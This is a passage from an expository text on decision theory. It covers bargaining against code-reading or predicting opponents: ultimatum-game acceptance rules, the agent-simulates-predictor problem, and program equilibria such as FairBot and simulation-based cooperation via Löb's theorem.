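Suppose the proposer reads the threshold correctly with probability $R$ and offers it, and offers an even split when it misreads. A program with a $5 threshold then gets $5 every time. A program with a $9 threshold gets $9 when the proposer reads it correctly and nothing otherwise, so its average is $9R$. The higher threshold is better when

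$$9R>5, \qquad \text{or} \qquad R>\tfrac{5}{9}\approx 0.556.$$

The proposer therefore has to read the code correctly about 56% of the time. With a $6 threshold, the proposer would have to be right more than 83% of the time for the program to average more than $5. The lower demand is riskier because both programs lose $5 when the proposer misreads them, but the $6 program gains only $1 when the proposer reads it correctly.

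These figures depend on how the proposer errs. If it offers $1 whenever it misreads, programs with thresholds of $5 and $9 both reject the mistaken offers, so the $9 threshold is better at any accuracy above zero. If it instead confuses the two programs, it sometimes offers $9 to the program with the $5 threshold. That program then averages $5R+9(1-R)=9-4R$, while the other averages $9R$, so the $9 threshold is better only when $R$ exceeds 9/13, or about 69%.

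An exception that lets the responder's program accept $5 when the proposer has made an honest mistake is safe only if the program can tell real mistakes from faked ones. Otherwise, a proposer who reads the exception can offer $5 and make it look like a mistake.

Some proposers can't change their offer. Yudkowsky's example is a field that yields an "unfair" amount of grain. The unfairness would be a poor reason not to harvest it. If the offer is $2 whatever the responder's code contains, a policy of accepting gets $2 and one of rejecting gets nothing, so policy selection recommends accepting, as do causal and evidential decision theory.

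Yudkowsky cites a 2003 experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, in which responders were far more likely to accept $2 when the rules prevented the proposer from offering more. He thinks this resembles the behaviour of algorithms that take into account that other algorithms are reasoning about them. A simpler explanation is that people resent a low offer more when the proposer could have made a higher one.

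### Rejecting low offers at random

If offers can include cents, a program that always rejects less than $5 will reject $4.99 from a proposer who honestly believes that is the fair amount, and both sides will get nothing. A program that always accepts slightly less than $5 avoids this, but a proposer who reads the code will then always offer that lower amount.

Yudkowsky suggests that the responder accept any offer of $5 or more, and accept a lower offer only with some probability. That probability should be just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making the lower offer. If $s$ is the offer and $p(s)$ is the probability of accepting it, the proposer expects $(10-s)\,p(s)$. An even split gives the proposer $5, so the rule requires

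$$(10-s)\,p(s)<5, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p(s)<\frac{5}{10-s}.$$

A proposer who offers $2 would keep $8, so the responder must accept with a probability under 5/8, or 0.625. At 0.62, the proposer expects $4.96 and would do better to offer $5. The last column below gives the acceptance rates that Yudkowsky quotes from one experiment with people.

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Accept with probability under | Responder's average at that limit | People accepted |
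|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 0.833 | $3.33 | 79% |
| $3 | $7 | 0.714 | $2.14 | 45% |
| $2 | $8 | 0.625 | $1.25 | 27% |
| $1 | $9 | 0.556 | $0.56 | 20% |

Yudkowsky sets the probability of acceptance slightly below the limit by raising the limit to the power 1.01. The proposer's average payoff then falls from $4.99 for an offer of $4 to $4.97 for an offer of $1. He aims to remove the incentive for low offers while destroying as little money as possible.

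People punish low offers much more harshly than this. Yudkowsky suggests that harshness may make sense when proposers cannot tell responders apart. Suppose most responders accept $3 with probability 0.7, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, but some "doves" accept it with probability 0.9. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove, offering $3 to everyone earns more than the $5 from an even split. The other responders would have to reject $3 more often to make it unprofitable again. A proposer who reads the code can identify the doves and make low offers only to them, so the other responders don't need to be harsher.

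A commenter on the forum post *Probabilistic Negotiation* objects that random rejection can't get a better offer from a rational proposer than a fixed threshold of $5. This is correct if the proposer wants only money and reads the code accurately, because such a proposer offers $5 to either program. But if a proposer insists on offering $4, the fixed threshold gets nothing, while random rejection gets about $3.33 on average. Accepting every time would get $4, so random rejection gives up about 67 cents to discourage such offers.

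Random rejection does not avoid the dispute about resolute choice, because if the draw goes against an offer of $2, the program has to give up $2 that it could still take. Another comment under the same post is about a proposer that fixed its offer at 20% before hearing about the rule. If the proposer could not have foreseen the rule, rejecting has no influence on the offer and the responder should take the money. But if the proposer read the code and locked in its offer to get around the rule, accepting would reward that.

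The rule also works only if the proposer can't predict the random draw. Suppose the program compares one random number with the limits in the table, and the proposer has the seed that produces it. The proposer can then offer the lowest amount the program will accept, which is $1 about 56% of the time and $5 about 17% of the time. The responder averages about $2.27, less than half of what it would get with a fixed threshold of $5.

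*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who tried the idea at work. The employee told a manager in advance that they would certainly stay after the highest performance rating, stay with 90% probability after an average one, and stay with 50% probability if put on an improvement plan. The employee received an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die, and stayed. The manager never saw the roll and had to trust that the employee would abide by it, whereas a proposer with a program's source code can check the rule directly.

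### Why $5, and what happens when the sides disagree

Yudkowsky takes the $5 figure from the Shapley value rather than deriving it from the rule. The Shapley value gives each player the average amount it adds when the players join a group in random order. The first to join adds nothing, because one player alone cannot get the money, and the second adds $10. Each player is equally likely to join second, so each gets $5. Nash's bargaining solution also gives each player $5 if utility is measured in dollars.

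The answer changes if one side has an alternative. Suppose the proposer still gets $4 from someone else when the responder rejects. An offer of $2 that the responder accepts with probability 0.625 is worth 0.625 × $8 + 0.375 × $4 = $6.50 to the proposer, more than the $5 it gets from an even split. Nash's solution would give the proposer $7 and the responder $3, so the responder would have to recalculate its acceptance probabilities from that split.

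A more serious problem is that the same rule can enforce an unfair split. If an owner decides that the responder's fair share is $F$, the program can accept any lower offer $s$ with probability just under $(10-F)/(10-s)$. With $F = 9$, it accepts an even split less than 20% of the time. A proposer who wants only money and takes the code as given will offer $9. Random rejection makes it unprofitable to offer less than $F$, but it gives the owner no reason to choose $F = 5$.

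Yudkowsky's remedy is for the proposer to have a policy too. If a robot is designed to reject everything below $9, the proposer should offer $9 with a probability of at most 55%. The robot then averages at most $4.95, so its owner would have done better to accept $5. At 55%, the proposer earns 55 cents on average instead of a certain $1. A causal proposer won't accept this loss once the robot's code is fixed. The proposer can read the robot's program, but the policy protects the proposer only if owners can also predict it before they write their programs.

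Yudkowsky's forum post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* considers two sides that sincerely disagree about what is fair. It recommends accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under the bargain one considers fair. Suppose the responder thinks $5 is fair and the proposer thinks the responder deserves only $4. If the proposer offers $4 and the responder follows the random rule, the proposer averages just under $5 and the responder about $3.33. Together they lose about $1.67, but the proposer gains nothing from its more selfish idea of fairness. *Cooperative Oracles* generalises the approach by giving each player a set of outcomes that it regards as fair.

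In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposes a less wasteful compromise, in which each side gets what the other side considers its fair share. Here the proposer would get $5 and the responder $4, so together they would lose only $1. This would be possible in a game that let the players discard part of the money, but not in the ultimatum game, where a rejection destroys both shares.

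Another commenter objects that, under Armstrong's compromise, the proposer's payoff doesn't depend on what it thinks the responder deserves. It could name $1 instead of $4 and still get $5, so even slight spite would lead it to name $1. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the proposer loses about two cents by making the same change, which is enough to deter one that cares only about money. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has derived such an equilibrium from a formal decision theory. He also says Armstrong had earlier proved that no bargaining rule can both avoid all waste and give players no incentive to lie about what they want.

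## Splitting ten dollars against an opponent who predicts the demand

In the ultimatum game, the responder sees an offer before deciding, but in the game with Ann's folded slip, each player writes down a demand without seeing the other's. Vladimir Slepnev, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, used a version of the folded-slip game in 2011 to raise a problem for very good predictors. In his version, each player writes a whole number from 0 to 10 and gets that many dollars, unless the two numbers add up to more than 10, in which case both get nothing.

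Soares and Fallenstein discuss the game with a human as the agent. The predictor is a program that can fully simulate the human and chooses using the proof-searching algorithm from the blackmail cases. The human doesn't know how the program works, but remembers hearing that it predicts very well. The human reasons that the program will foresee a demand of 9 and write 1, and so writes 9. The program does foresee this and writes 1, since any higher number would get it nothing.

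Soares and Fallenstein find this uncomfortable, because the player with more predictive power "loses" to the "dumber" one. An even split would have given the program $5. (A demand of 10 would fail, as a $10 threshold does in the ultimatum game.)

### Why being predictable works as a commitment

Suppose the human instead writes 9 in full view and leaves the room before the other player writes anything. A comment under *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the outcome would be the same. The human has made a commitment, and another comment connects this with the economist Thomas Schelling's work on why commitments often benefit the people who make them. The other player has a reason to write 5 only as long as the human might write 5 too.

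A critic in the same discussion correctly objects that the human in Slepnev's game made a move without committing to it. The human could have written 5 until the last moment. But after simulating the human, the predictor has only one possible number to consider, so it calculates its own demand as it would if the human had committed to that number.

This commitment is also unusually easy to keep. The hitchhiker in town would gain $1,000 by not paying, and a responder with a $9 threshold would gain a dollar by accepting $1. But a player who has written 9 and then learns that the other wrote 1 would gain nothing by changing the 9, because (9, 1) is a Nash equilibrium even when nobody predicts anything. A predictor who always gives the best response lets the agent choose which equilibrium the two of them play.

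The same critic notes that the human is a good predictor too, since the human foresees that the program will demand $1. Only the human profits, because the human knows the program's policy, which is to demand whatever is left, and can choose the demand that does best against it. The program knows only the number the human will demand and can only reply to it. In this game, a rough idea of how an opponent would respond to different demands is worth more than detailed knowledge of what the opponent will demand.

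### What each theory recommends

If the predictor simulates the agent perfectly and writes down whatever is left as its own demand, an evidential agent treats any demand it makes up to 9 as conclusive evidence that the predictor wrote the remainder. The agent therefore expects to receive whatever it demands, up to 9, so evidential decision theory recommends 9. Functional decision theory does too, because setting the program's output to 9 also sets the predictor's forecast to 9.

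Causal decision theory treats the predictor's number as fixed, so its advice depends on what the agent already expects to do. An agent that expects to write 5 is sure that the predictor wrote 5. Writing 6 would get it nothing and writing 4 would get it a dollar less, so it writes 5. By the same reasoning, an agent that expects to write 9 is sure that the predictor wrote 1 and writes 9, and an agent that expects to write 2 writes 2. All three policies are therefore ratifiable.

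In this game, leaning towards a demand makes that demand look better. The reverse happens in Death in Damascus, where leaning towards one city makes the other look better, so neither choice is stable. Suppose the agent is undecided between 5 and 9, and believes the predictor wrote 1 with probability $p$ and 5 otherwise. Writing 9 is worth $9p$ in expectation, and writing 5 is worth 5 either way. If $p$ starts above 5/9, the agent leans towards 9, which raises $p$ further until the agent is certain of 9. If $p$ starts below 5/9, the agent ends up at 5. Two agents with the same theory and the same goal can therefore finish four dollars apart because they started with slightly different values of $p$.

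The owner can exploit this by writing a program that demands 9, which causal decision theory recommends if the owner acts before the predictor reads anything. Once running, a program that reasons causally and knows it will write 9 has no reason to write anything else, whereas in Newcomb's problem a causal program would want to abandon the owner's plan.

A program might also wonder whether it is the predictor's simulation. In Newcomb's problem, this kind of self-locating belief gives a causal agent a reason to choose the better policy. It does not help here. Suppose the other instance demands $x$, both instances want the original to have the money, and the agent gives probability $s$ to being the simulation. The value of demanding $y$ is

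$$U(y)=\begin{cases}(1-s)\,y & \text{if } y<x,\\ x & \text{if } y=x,\\ s\,x & \text{if } y>x.\end{cases}$$

If the agent asks for less than $x$ and is the simulation, the predictor writes a larger number, and the original's demand takes the total over 10. If the agent asks for more than $x$, it gets nothing if it is the original; if it is the simulation, the predictor writes a smaller number, but the original still gets only $x$. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the original, and the other instance asks for 5. Asking for 9 is then worth 2.50 and asking for 4 is worth 2, so both instances stay at 5. The same holds for every positive $x$ and every $s$ strictly between 0 and 1.

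Both instances would be better off if they both demanded $9, but neither can bring this about by changing only its own demand. An agent that selects a policy sets both demands at once, so it picks $9.

### A predictor that sometimes guesses

Suppose the predictor forecasts correctly with probability $r$ and writes whatever is left, but writes 5 when it fails. The calculation is then the same as in the ultimatum game when a mistaken proposer offers an even split, and a demand of 9 is better than a demand of 5 when

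$$r>\tfrac{5}{9}\approx 0.556.$$

The causal agent also stops accepting 9 when $r$ falls below 5/9. If it expects to write 9, it thinks the predictor wrote 1 with probability $r$ and 5 otherwise, so writing 9 has an expected payoff of $9r$, while switching to 5 would get it 5 for certain. Above 5/9, evidential decision theory requires 9, while causal decision theory permits either 9 or 5.

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* analyzes a smaller version in which the players write numbers from 0 to 3 and the limit is 3. Against a predictor that is right with probability $p$, demanding 2 yields $2p$ on average and demanding 1 yields 1, so the greedy demand of 2 is better than the safe demand of 1 when $p$ exceeds $1/2$. In general, the greedy demand is better when the predictor's accuracy exceeds the safe demand divided by the greedy one, so the required accuracy falls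 as the greedy demand grows relative to the safe one.

### Whether the predictor should give way

Once the predictor has foreseen a 9, it can have $1 or nothing. Under both causal and evidential decision theory, it should write 1. Kovařík and colleagues assume the same behaviour in their simulation games, so the simulator never carries out a threat that would cost it money. They acknowledge that this assumption limits where their results apply.

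A predictor could instead follow a policy of writing 5 whenever it predicts a demand above 5. An agent that knows this gets $5 by demanding 5 and nothing by demanding more, so it demands 5, and the predictor makes $5 instead of $1. The policy deters only agents that know about it, or can work it out, before they choose. Because the game is played once, they can't learn it from earlier refusals and need another source, such as published code.

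It is doubtful whether Slepnev's human meets that condition. The human admits not knowing how the program works, and writes 9 because the program is known for predicting well and, on an unstated assumption, would rather have a dollar than nothing. If the human would have written 9 whatever the program's policy was, refusing would only have cost the program a dollar. If the human would have heard that the program was tougher, being tougher would have earned it $4 more.

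The extreme case of an opponent that cannot adapt is a rock with 9 written on it. Several comments on the forum post discuss a rock that, left on an accelerator pedal, beats any intelligent driver at Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. One commenter replies that the rock's advantage is having nothing to lose, rather than being stupid. Another thinks it makes no sense to call the rock a winner, because one could equally say that gravity wins whenever somebody decides not to jump off a roof. On that view, the predictor doesn't lose to a rock marked 9 and should take the remaining dollar.

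If predictors concede to any program that cannot adapt, an owner will deliberately write a one-line program that always demands $9. Even a perfect reading of the program may not reveal whether the owner chose it for that reason.

The cost of the mistake depends on how common each kind of opponent is. Let a fraction $a$ of opponents be agents, or owners of agents, that foresee the predictor's policy and choose their demand accordingly. The rest demand 9 regardless.

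| Predictor's policy | Gets from those who foresee it | Gets from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| **Always write whatever is left** | $1 | $1 |
| **Write 5 against anything above 5** | $5 | $0 |
| **Give way to a 9 only 55% of the time** | $5 | $0.55 |

Always giving way earns 1 on average and always punishing earns $5a$, so punishing is better if more than a fifth of opponents can foresee it. The policy in the last row adapts Yudkowsky's remedy for the stubborn robot in the ultimatum game. A demand of 9 is then worth at most 4.95 to the agent, so demanding 5 is better, provided the predictor also limits how often it gives way to 6, 7 and 8. The predictor still collects something from the rocks. This policy beats always giving way when

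$$5a+0.55\,(1-a)>1,$$

which is true once $a$ exceeds about 10%. As in the ultimatum game, it works only if the other side cannot foresee the random draw.

One commenter asks why the program doesn't rewrite itself to always demand 9. If the human found out in time, the human would write 1. Otherwise, both would write 9 and get nothing. The problem is that the program can see the human's reasoning but has no reliable way to show the human its own.

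### An agent that can compute the prediction

The AI researcher Gary Drescher posed a related problem, "agent simulates predictor", and Slepnev gave it a formal model. The agent faces Newcomb's problem and has far more computing power than the predictor, so it can run the predictor's whole program. The predictor can't run the agent's whole program, but it can still forecast the agent's choice by reasoning about the code more abstractly, as the human did about the program in the number game.

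The agent computes the prediction and learns what is in the opaque box. The contents now seem independent of its choice, and whatever they are, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. The predictor can work out that such an agent will take both, so it leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't compute the prediction might have treated it as depending on its choice and left with $1,000,000.

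*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes this precise by giving the two sides different kinds of strength. One can search through more proofs, and the other has stronger axioms. The weaker axioms are Peano arithmetic, and the stronger ones are ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. The agent uses the proof search from the blackmail cases, starting with an outcome of $1,001,000 and working down. The predictor fills the box only if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box.

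| | Predictor searches | Agent searches | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent trusts the predictor** | all proofs in Peano arithmetic | ZFC proofs up to a length limit | $1,000,000 |
| **Agent simulates the predictor** | ZFC proofs up to a length limit | all proofs in Peano arithmetic | $1,000 |

In the top row, the agent can't follow the predictor's search to its end, but its axioms imply that the predictor's conclusions are true. The agent's own search is limited, so each step of it, and the action it leads to, can be proved in Peano arithmetic. The agent can therefore prove, without running the predictor, that the predictor will find a proof of one-boxing if and only if the agent one-boxes, so taking one box leads to $1,000,000. As long as ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof of anything better, so it takes one box and gets the $1,000,000.

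In the bottom row, the predictor's search is the limited one, so the agent can trace it. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both leads to $1,001,000 and takes both. If it is empty, the agent proves that taking both leads to $1,000, finds no proof of a better result, and again takes both. The predictor can prove all this quickly from its axioms, so it leaves the box empty.

A commenter on the post partly defends the second agent. The agent cannot prove from its own axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so perhaps it has no good reason to trust the prediction and is right to two-box given what it knows. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent can prove that one-boxing leads to $0 but not that it leads to $1,000,000.

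Policy selection doesn't remove the problem by itself. Under policy selection, the hitchhiker sets aside what it has *observed*. This agent has observed nothing about the opaque box but has calculated its contents, so it would also have to set aside something it can prove.

If the agent decided not to run the predictor, it would have to do so before it had the answer. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* describes an agent that makes such an early decision with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs the inductor for a short time and uses the rough probabilities to choose a policy for using the results of all its later thinking. It can't yet tell what the predictor will do, but it can tell that the prediction tends to match its policy, so it chooses to take one box. If the predictor has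 enough time to simulate this early choice, it fills the box, and the agent sticks to the policy even after computing that the box is full.

The post calls the method a "dirty trick" because the result depends on when the agent chooses. The agent has to choose after its probabilities are no longer close to nonsense but before it has computed the prediction. The post gives no general rule for finding that moment. A predictor in the number game could use the same trick by choosing how to treat greedy demands before it simulates anyone, but this would help only if its opponent could follow the early choice, which Slepnev's human could not.

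*Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* questions whether failing this test counts against an agent. Newcomb's problem is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard because only the predicted act matters. The post argues that the algorithm also matters in this test, because the predictor can forecast only agents whose algorithms stay within certain limits. A simple example supports the objection. Suppose a predictor runs the agent for a million steps and assumes that it will take both boxes if it hasn't finished. An agent that takes one box after two million steps finds that box empty, although its act is the one the predictor rewards. The agent's payoff therefore depends on its running time as well as its act. The test may still be useful, because a real bargaining partner may also have limited time to study a program, and an owner can make the program decide quickly.

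### Free simulation that hurts the simulator

A predictor in the number game might hope to do better by ignoring its ability. Kovařík and colleagues show why this can fail even when using the ability is voluntary and free. Their Commitment Game has the following payoffs, with the simulator's first:

| | Other plays Left | Other plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator plays Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Simulator plays Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

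Without simulation, Left dominates Right for the other player, who gets one more from it in either row. The simulator expects Left and plays Down, so the only equilibrium gives the simulator 2 and the other player 1. If the simulator can instead see the other player's choice before giving its best response, it answers Left with Down, which gives the other player 1, and Right with Up, which gives the other player 2. The other player therefore prefers Right even though Left dominates it, and the simulator's payoff drops from 2 to 1.

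The old equilibrium still exists when simulation is free, but it is fragile. If there is any chance that the other player will choose Right by mistake, the simulator does better by simulating than by playing Down blindly. Once it always simulates, the other player switches to Right on purpose. If somebody pays the simulator to simulate, the old equilibrium disappears.

A small fee for looking does not remove the simulator's disadvantage either. If looking costs 0.2, then in one equilibrium the other player chooses Right 90% of the time, and the simulator looks half the time and otherwise plays Up. The simulator averages 0.9 and the other player 2. The fee does make the old equilibrium more stable, because a simulator that is nearly sure the other player will choose Left now saves the fee by not looking.

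If the simulator could commit to playing Down against Right as well, it would get its 2 back, because the other player would then get nothing from Right. This is another form of the policy of punishing a demand for 9. If the other player chose Right anyway, the simulator would get 0 instead of 1.

Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and a third in which both choose at random. Kovařík and colleagues find that subsidised simulation leaves only the equilibrium in which the simulated driver goes straight and the simulator foresees this and swerves. Suppose that swerving alone is worth −1, going straight while the other swerves is worth 1, a crash is worth −10, and both swerving is worth 0 to each. In the random equilibrium, each driver goes straight 10% of the time and averages −0.1. With subsidised simulation, the simulator always gets −1 plus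 the subsidy.

Whether a player should regret being able to simulate depends on what would have happened otherwise. Kovařík and colleagues say that in games of this type the random equilibrium is worse for both players than either of the others, so losing it can benefit even the simulator. This is true of Battle of the Sexes, where two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events, and choosing at random often leaves them apart. But it is false for Chicken with the payoffs above, where the simulator gets −0.1 in the random equilibrium and −1 by yielding. Simulation is more clearly useful in a game such as Stag Hunt, in which both hunters do best by hunting a stag together but might each settle for smaller prey out of caution. Subsidised simulation removes the cautious equilibrium, because the hunter being simulated commits to the stag.

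Kovařík and colleagues also mention the Threat Game, in which one player may threaten the other, as the researcher with the computer virus could. In one equilibrium, the researcher threatens and the target pays 100. In the other, the researcher makes no threat because the target would refuse. If somebody pays the researcher to simulate the target, the target's owner writes a program that refuses, which leaves only the second equilibrium. The researcher therefore loses the chance of 100 by being able to read the target's code. If the target simulates the researcher instead, the researcher commits to the threat and the target pays.

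## Two programs that read each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The program in Slepnev's game could read the human's reasoning but had no reliable way to show the human its own. Suppose instead that two owners each write a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. The programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
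|---|---|---|
| **Program cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Program defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the owners chose the acts themselves, defecting would dominate and both would get 1. In a *program game*, they instead submit programs that determine the acts. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither owner could do better by changing only their own program.

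The term "program equilibrium" comes from a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz, but the idea is older. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces it to R. Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1998. Tennenholtz and these three earlier writers all found the same way to make the programs cooperate.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

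Their program compares the other program's code with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise.

If both owners submit this program, the codes match and each owner gets 3. An owner who submits anything else makes the codes differ, so the other program defects and that owner gets at most 1. Neither owner gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 1 against one that always defects. Program games generally have many equilibria, some with very unequal payoffs.

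In a podcast interview by Filan (2026), *49*, Oesterheld points out that one extra space in the code is enough to break the cooperative equilibrium. Writing "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate" in place of "if the programs are equal, cooperate; otherwise defect" also breaks it. The two versions follow the same logic, but they defect against each other and their owners get 1 each. To avoid this, the owners would have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

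An owner could add a list of other programs to cooperate with, but would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it. Having the program check its opponent's code for some feature is easier but less safe. As Oesterheld remembers it, many programs in an early tournament searched their opponent's code for particular words, and the winning program contained those words but defected anyway.

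### Cooperating on proof

A sturdier program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study one such program, which they call FairBot, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

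As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. An owner whose program faces FairBot therefore gets 3 if both programs cooperate and at most 1 otherwise.

Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The outcome isn't obvious from this rule, because mutual defection would also fit it, since neither program would then have found a proof. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

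Write $\Box P$ for the statement "Peano arithmetic proves $P$". Löb's theorem says:

$$\text{If Peano arithmetic proves } \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then it proves } P.$$

The formula $\Box P \rightarrow P$ means that if $P$ is provable in Peano arithmetic, then $P$ is true. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove this formula only for statements $P$ that it can also prove, so it cannot prove in general that its provable statements are true.

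Let $A$ be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and $B$ the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Barasz and colleagues' argument has five steps.

1. The second program cooperates if it finds a proof that the first will, so $\Box A \rightarrow B$. For the same reason, $\Box B \rightarrow A$. Both facts follow from the code, and Peano arithmetic can prove them.
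2. If $A$ and $B$ are both provable, then both are true: $(\Box A \wedge \Box B) \rightarrow (A \wedge B)$.
3. A proof of "$A$ and $B$" contains a proof of each half: $\Box(A \wedge B) \rightarrow (\Box A \wedge \Box B)$.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give $\Box(A \wedge B) \rightarrow (A \wedge B)$.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves $A \wedge B$.

A proof that both programs cooperate therefore exists. Each program finds a proof of the other's cooperation, and cooperates.

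The proof of Löb's theorem explains step 5, which seems to derive its conclusion from nothing. Let $P$ be the statement that both programs cooperate. We can use a technique due to Kurt Gödel to write a sentence $L$ that is equivalent to "if $L$ is provable, then $P$".

Suppose that $L$ is provable. Then "if $L$ is provable, then $P$" is also provable, because it is equivalent to $L$. Peano arithmetic can also prove that $L$ is provable, by checking the proof line by line. Together these give a proof of $P$, and by step 4, $P$ is true if it is provable. So if $L$ is provable, then $P$. This conclusion is equivalent to $L$, and Peano arithmetic can carry out the argument for it, so Peano arithmetic proves $L$. Since $L$ is provable, $P$ follows.

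The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. Duclaux and colleagues analyse a reversed program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, because Löb's theorem now supplies a proof of mutual defection, even though the program sounds more trusting than FairBot.

Duclaux and colleagues also settle what happens when the reversed program meets FairBot, which had been an open problem. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must act in opposite ways. Since no program can exploit FairBot, FairBot defects and the reversed program cooperates, which leaves the reversed program's owner with a payoff of 0.

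No real program can search through infinitely many proofs. But Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that two programs that search only for proofs up to some maximum length also cooperate, provided the maximum is large enough. They can cooperate even if they have different maximums, are written in different programming languages, or use somewhat different axioms.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn its owner 5. Barasz and colleagues consider this a real flaw. To defend that view, they joke that a cold virus that could mutate into something worse, but doesn't, is technically an unconditional cooperator, yet nobody returns the favor by infecting their friends. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies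 of itself, but defects against programs that cooperate with everyone.

In practice, the proofs are hard to find. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do.

### Simulating the other program

A program can instead run its opponent and copy what the opponent does. If both programs do this, they never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having the program cooperate without running its opponent with a small probability $e$. Otherwise, the program runs its opponent, with its own code as the opponent's input, and copies the result.

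When two such programs meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first, and so on. Each run has probability $e$ of ending the chain, so the probability that the chain goes beyond $n$ runs is $(1-e)^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. With $e = 0.1$, a chain lasts ten runs on average, and only about one in 200 goes beyond 50. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move of the program it ran, so both players cooperate with probability one.

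Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The chain of simulations takes the place of the earlier rounds.

The probability $e$ has to be small, or the other owner will take advantage of the free cooperation. Suppose the other owner submits a program that cooperates with probability $p$, independently each time it runs. The simulating program then cooperates with probability $q = e + (1-e)p$, and the other owner's expected payoff is

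$$3pq+5(1-p)q+(1-p)(1-q)=1+4e+(3-5e)\,p-(1-e)\,p^2.$$

Always cooperating ($p = 1$) earns 3. Always defecting ($p = 0$) earns $1+4e$, which is more than 3 only if $e$ is above 1/2. But occasional defection becomes profitable sooner. Suppose the other program defects with a tiny probability $d$. Its real run then earns 5 instead of 3 with probability $d$, an expected gain of $2d$. The simulating program runs a copy of it with probability $1-e$, and if that copy defects, the owner gets 0 instead of 3, an expected loss of $3(1-e)d$. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

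$$2\le 3(1-e), \qquad \text{or} \qquad e\le \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The payoff curve bends downwards, so if defecting very rarely doesn't raise a program's payoff, defecting more often doesn't either. At $e = 0.4$, a program that always defects earns only 2.6, but one that defects one time in six earns about 3.02. The limit on $e$ depends on the payoffs, and Oesterheld, who uses 4 where the table above has 5, gets a limit of 2/3.

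This program is easy to write and works even on opponents that nobody understands. It earns slightly less against a program that always defects, $1-e$ on average instead of 1. Having three players causes a more serious problem. Each run would start $2(1-e)$ others on average, so if $e$ is small, the simulations multiply faster than they end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which they use to ensure that the whole tree of simulations ends.

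Owners who choose different methods can still cooperate. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld proves that FairBot and the simulating program cooperate. If there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, FairBot cooperates, and the simulating program copies it. Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate. The program that looks for exact copies cooperates with neither of them.

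### What an owner causes by submitting a program

These results don't require a new theory of rational choice, because an owner's choice of program affects the other program's act through ordinary causation. The other program reads or runs the submitted program, and its act depends on what it finds.

Suppose the other owner has submitted the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Under causal decision theory, submitting the same program is worth 3 and submitting any other is worth at most 1. The calculation treats the other owner's program as fixed, but the submission affects whether that program cooperates. Submitting a program that always defects is therefore not dominant in the program game, even though defecting is dominant in the table of acts. Evidential and functional decision theory give the same advice for the same reasons.

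A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues shows how much depends on this causal route. Suppose each owner could replace any program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other program. Each owner could then switch to defecting without changing the other program's act. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, if neither side randomises over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game, so both programs defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

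The programs do not need a decision theory. As Filan remarks, the rule "cooperate with a copy, otherwise defect" is written into the code, which does not calculate expected utility. The philosophical dispute arises again when a program that is already running does calculate expected utility.

### Two copies that have to choose

Suppose two copies of a program are each deciding whether to cooperate. They have the same input, and each knows that the other is a copy. Nobody will read any code from now on, so neither program's choice can affect the other's.

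The theories divide as they do over an opponent who usually acts as the agent does. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, whatever the chance that the other copy cooperates. Evidential and functional decision theory recommend cooperating, which they value at 3, against 1 for defecting. If hardware faults make the copies match only with probability $q$, cooperating has the higher evidential value when

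$$3q>5-4q, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q>\tfrac{5}{7}\approx 0.714.$$

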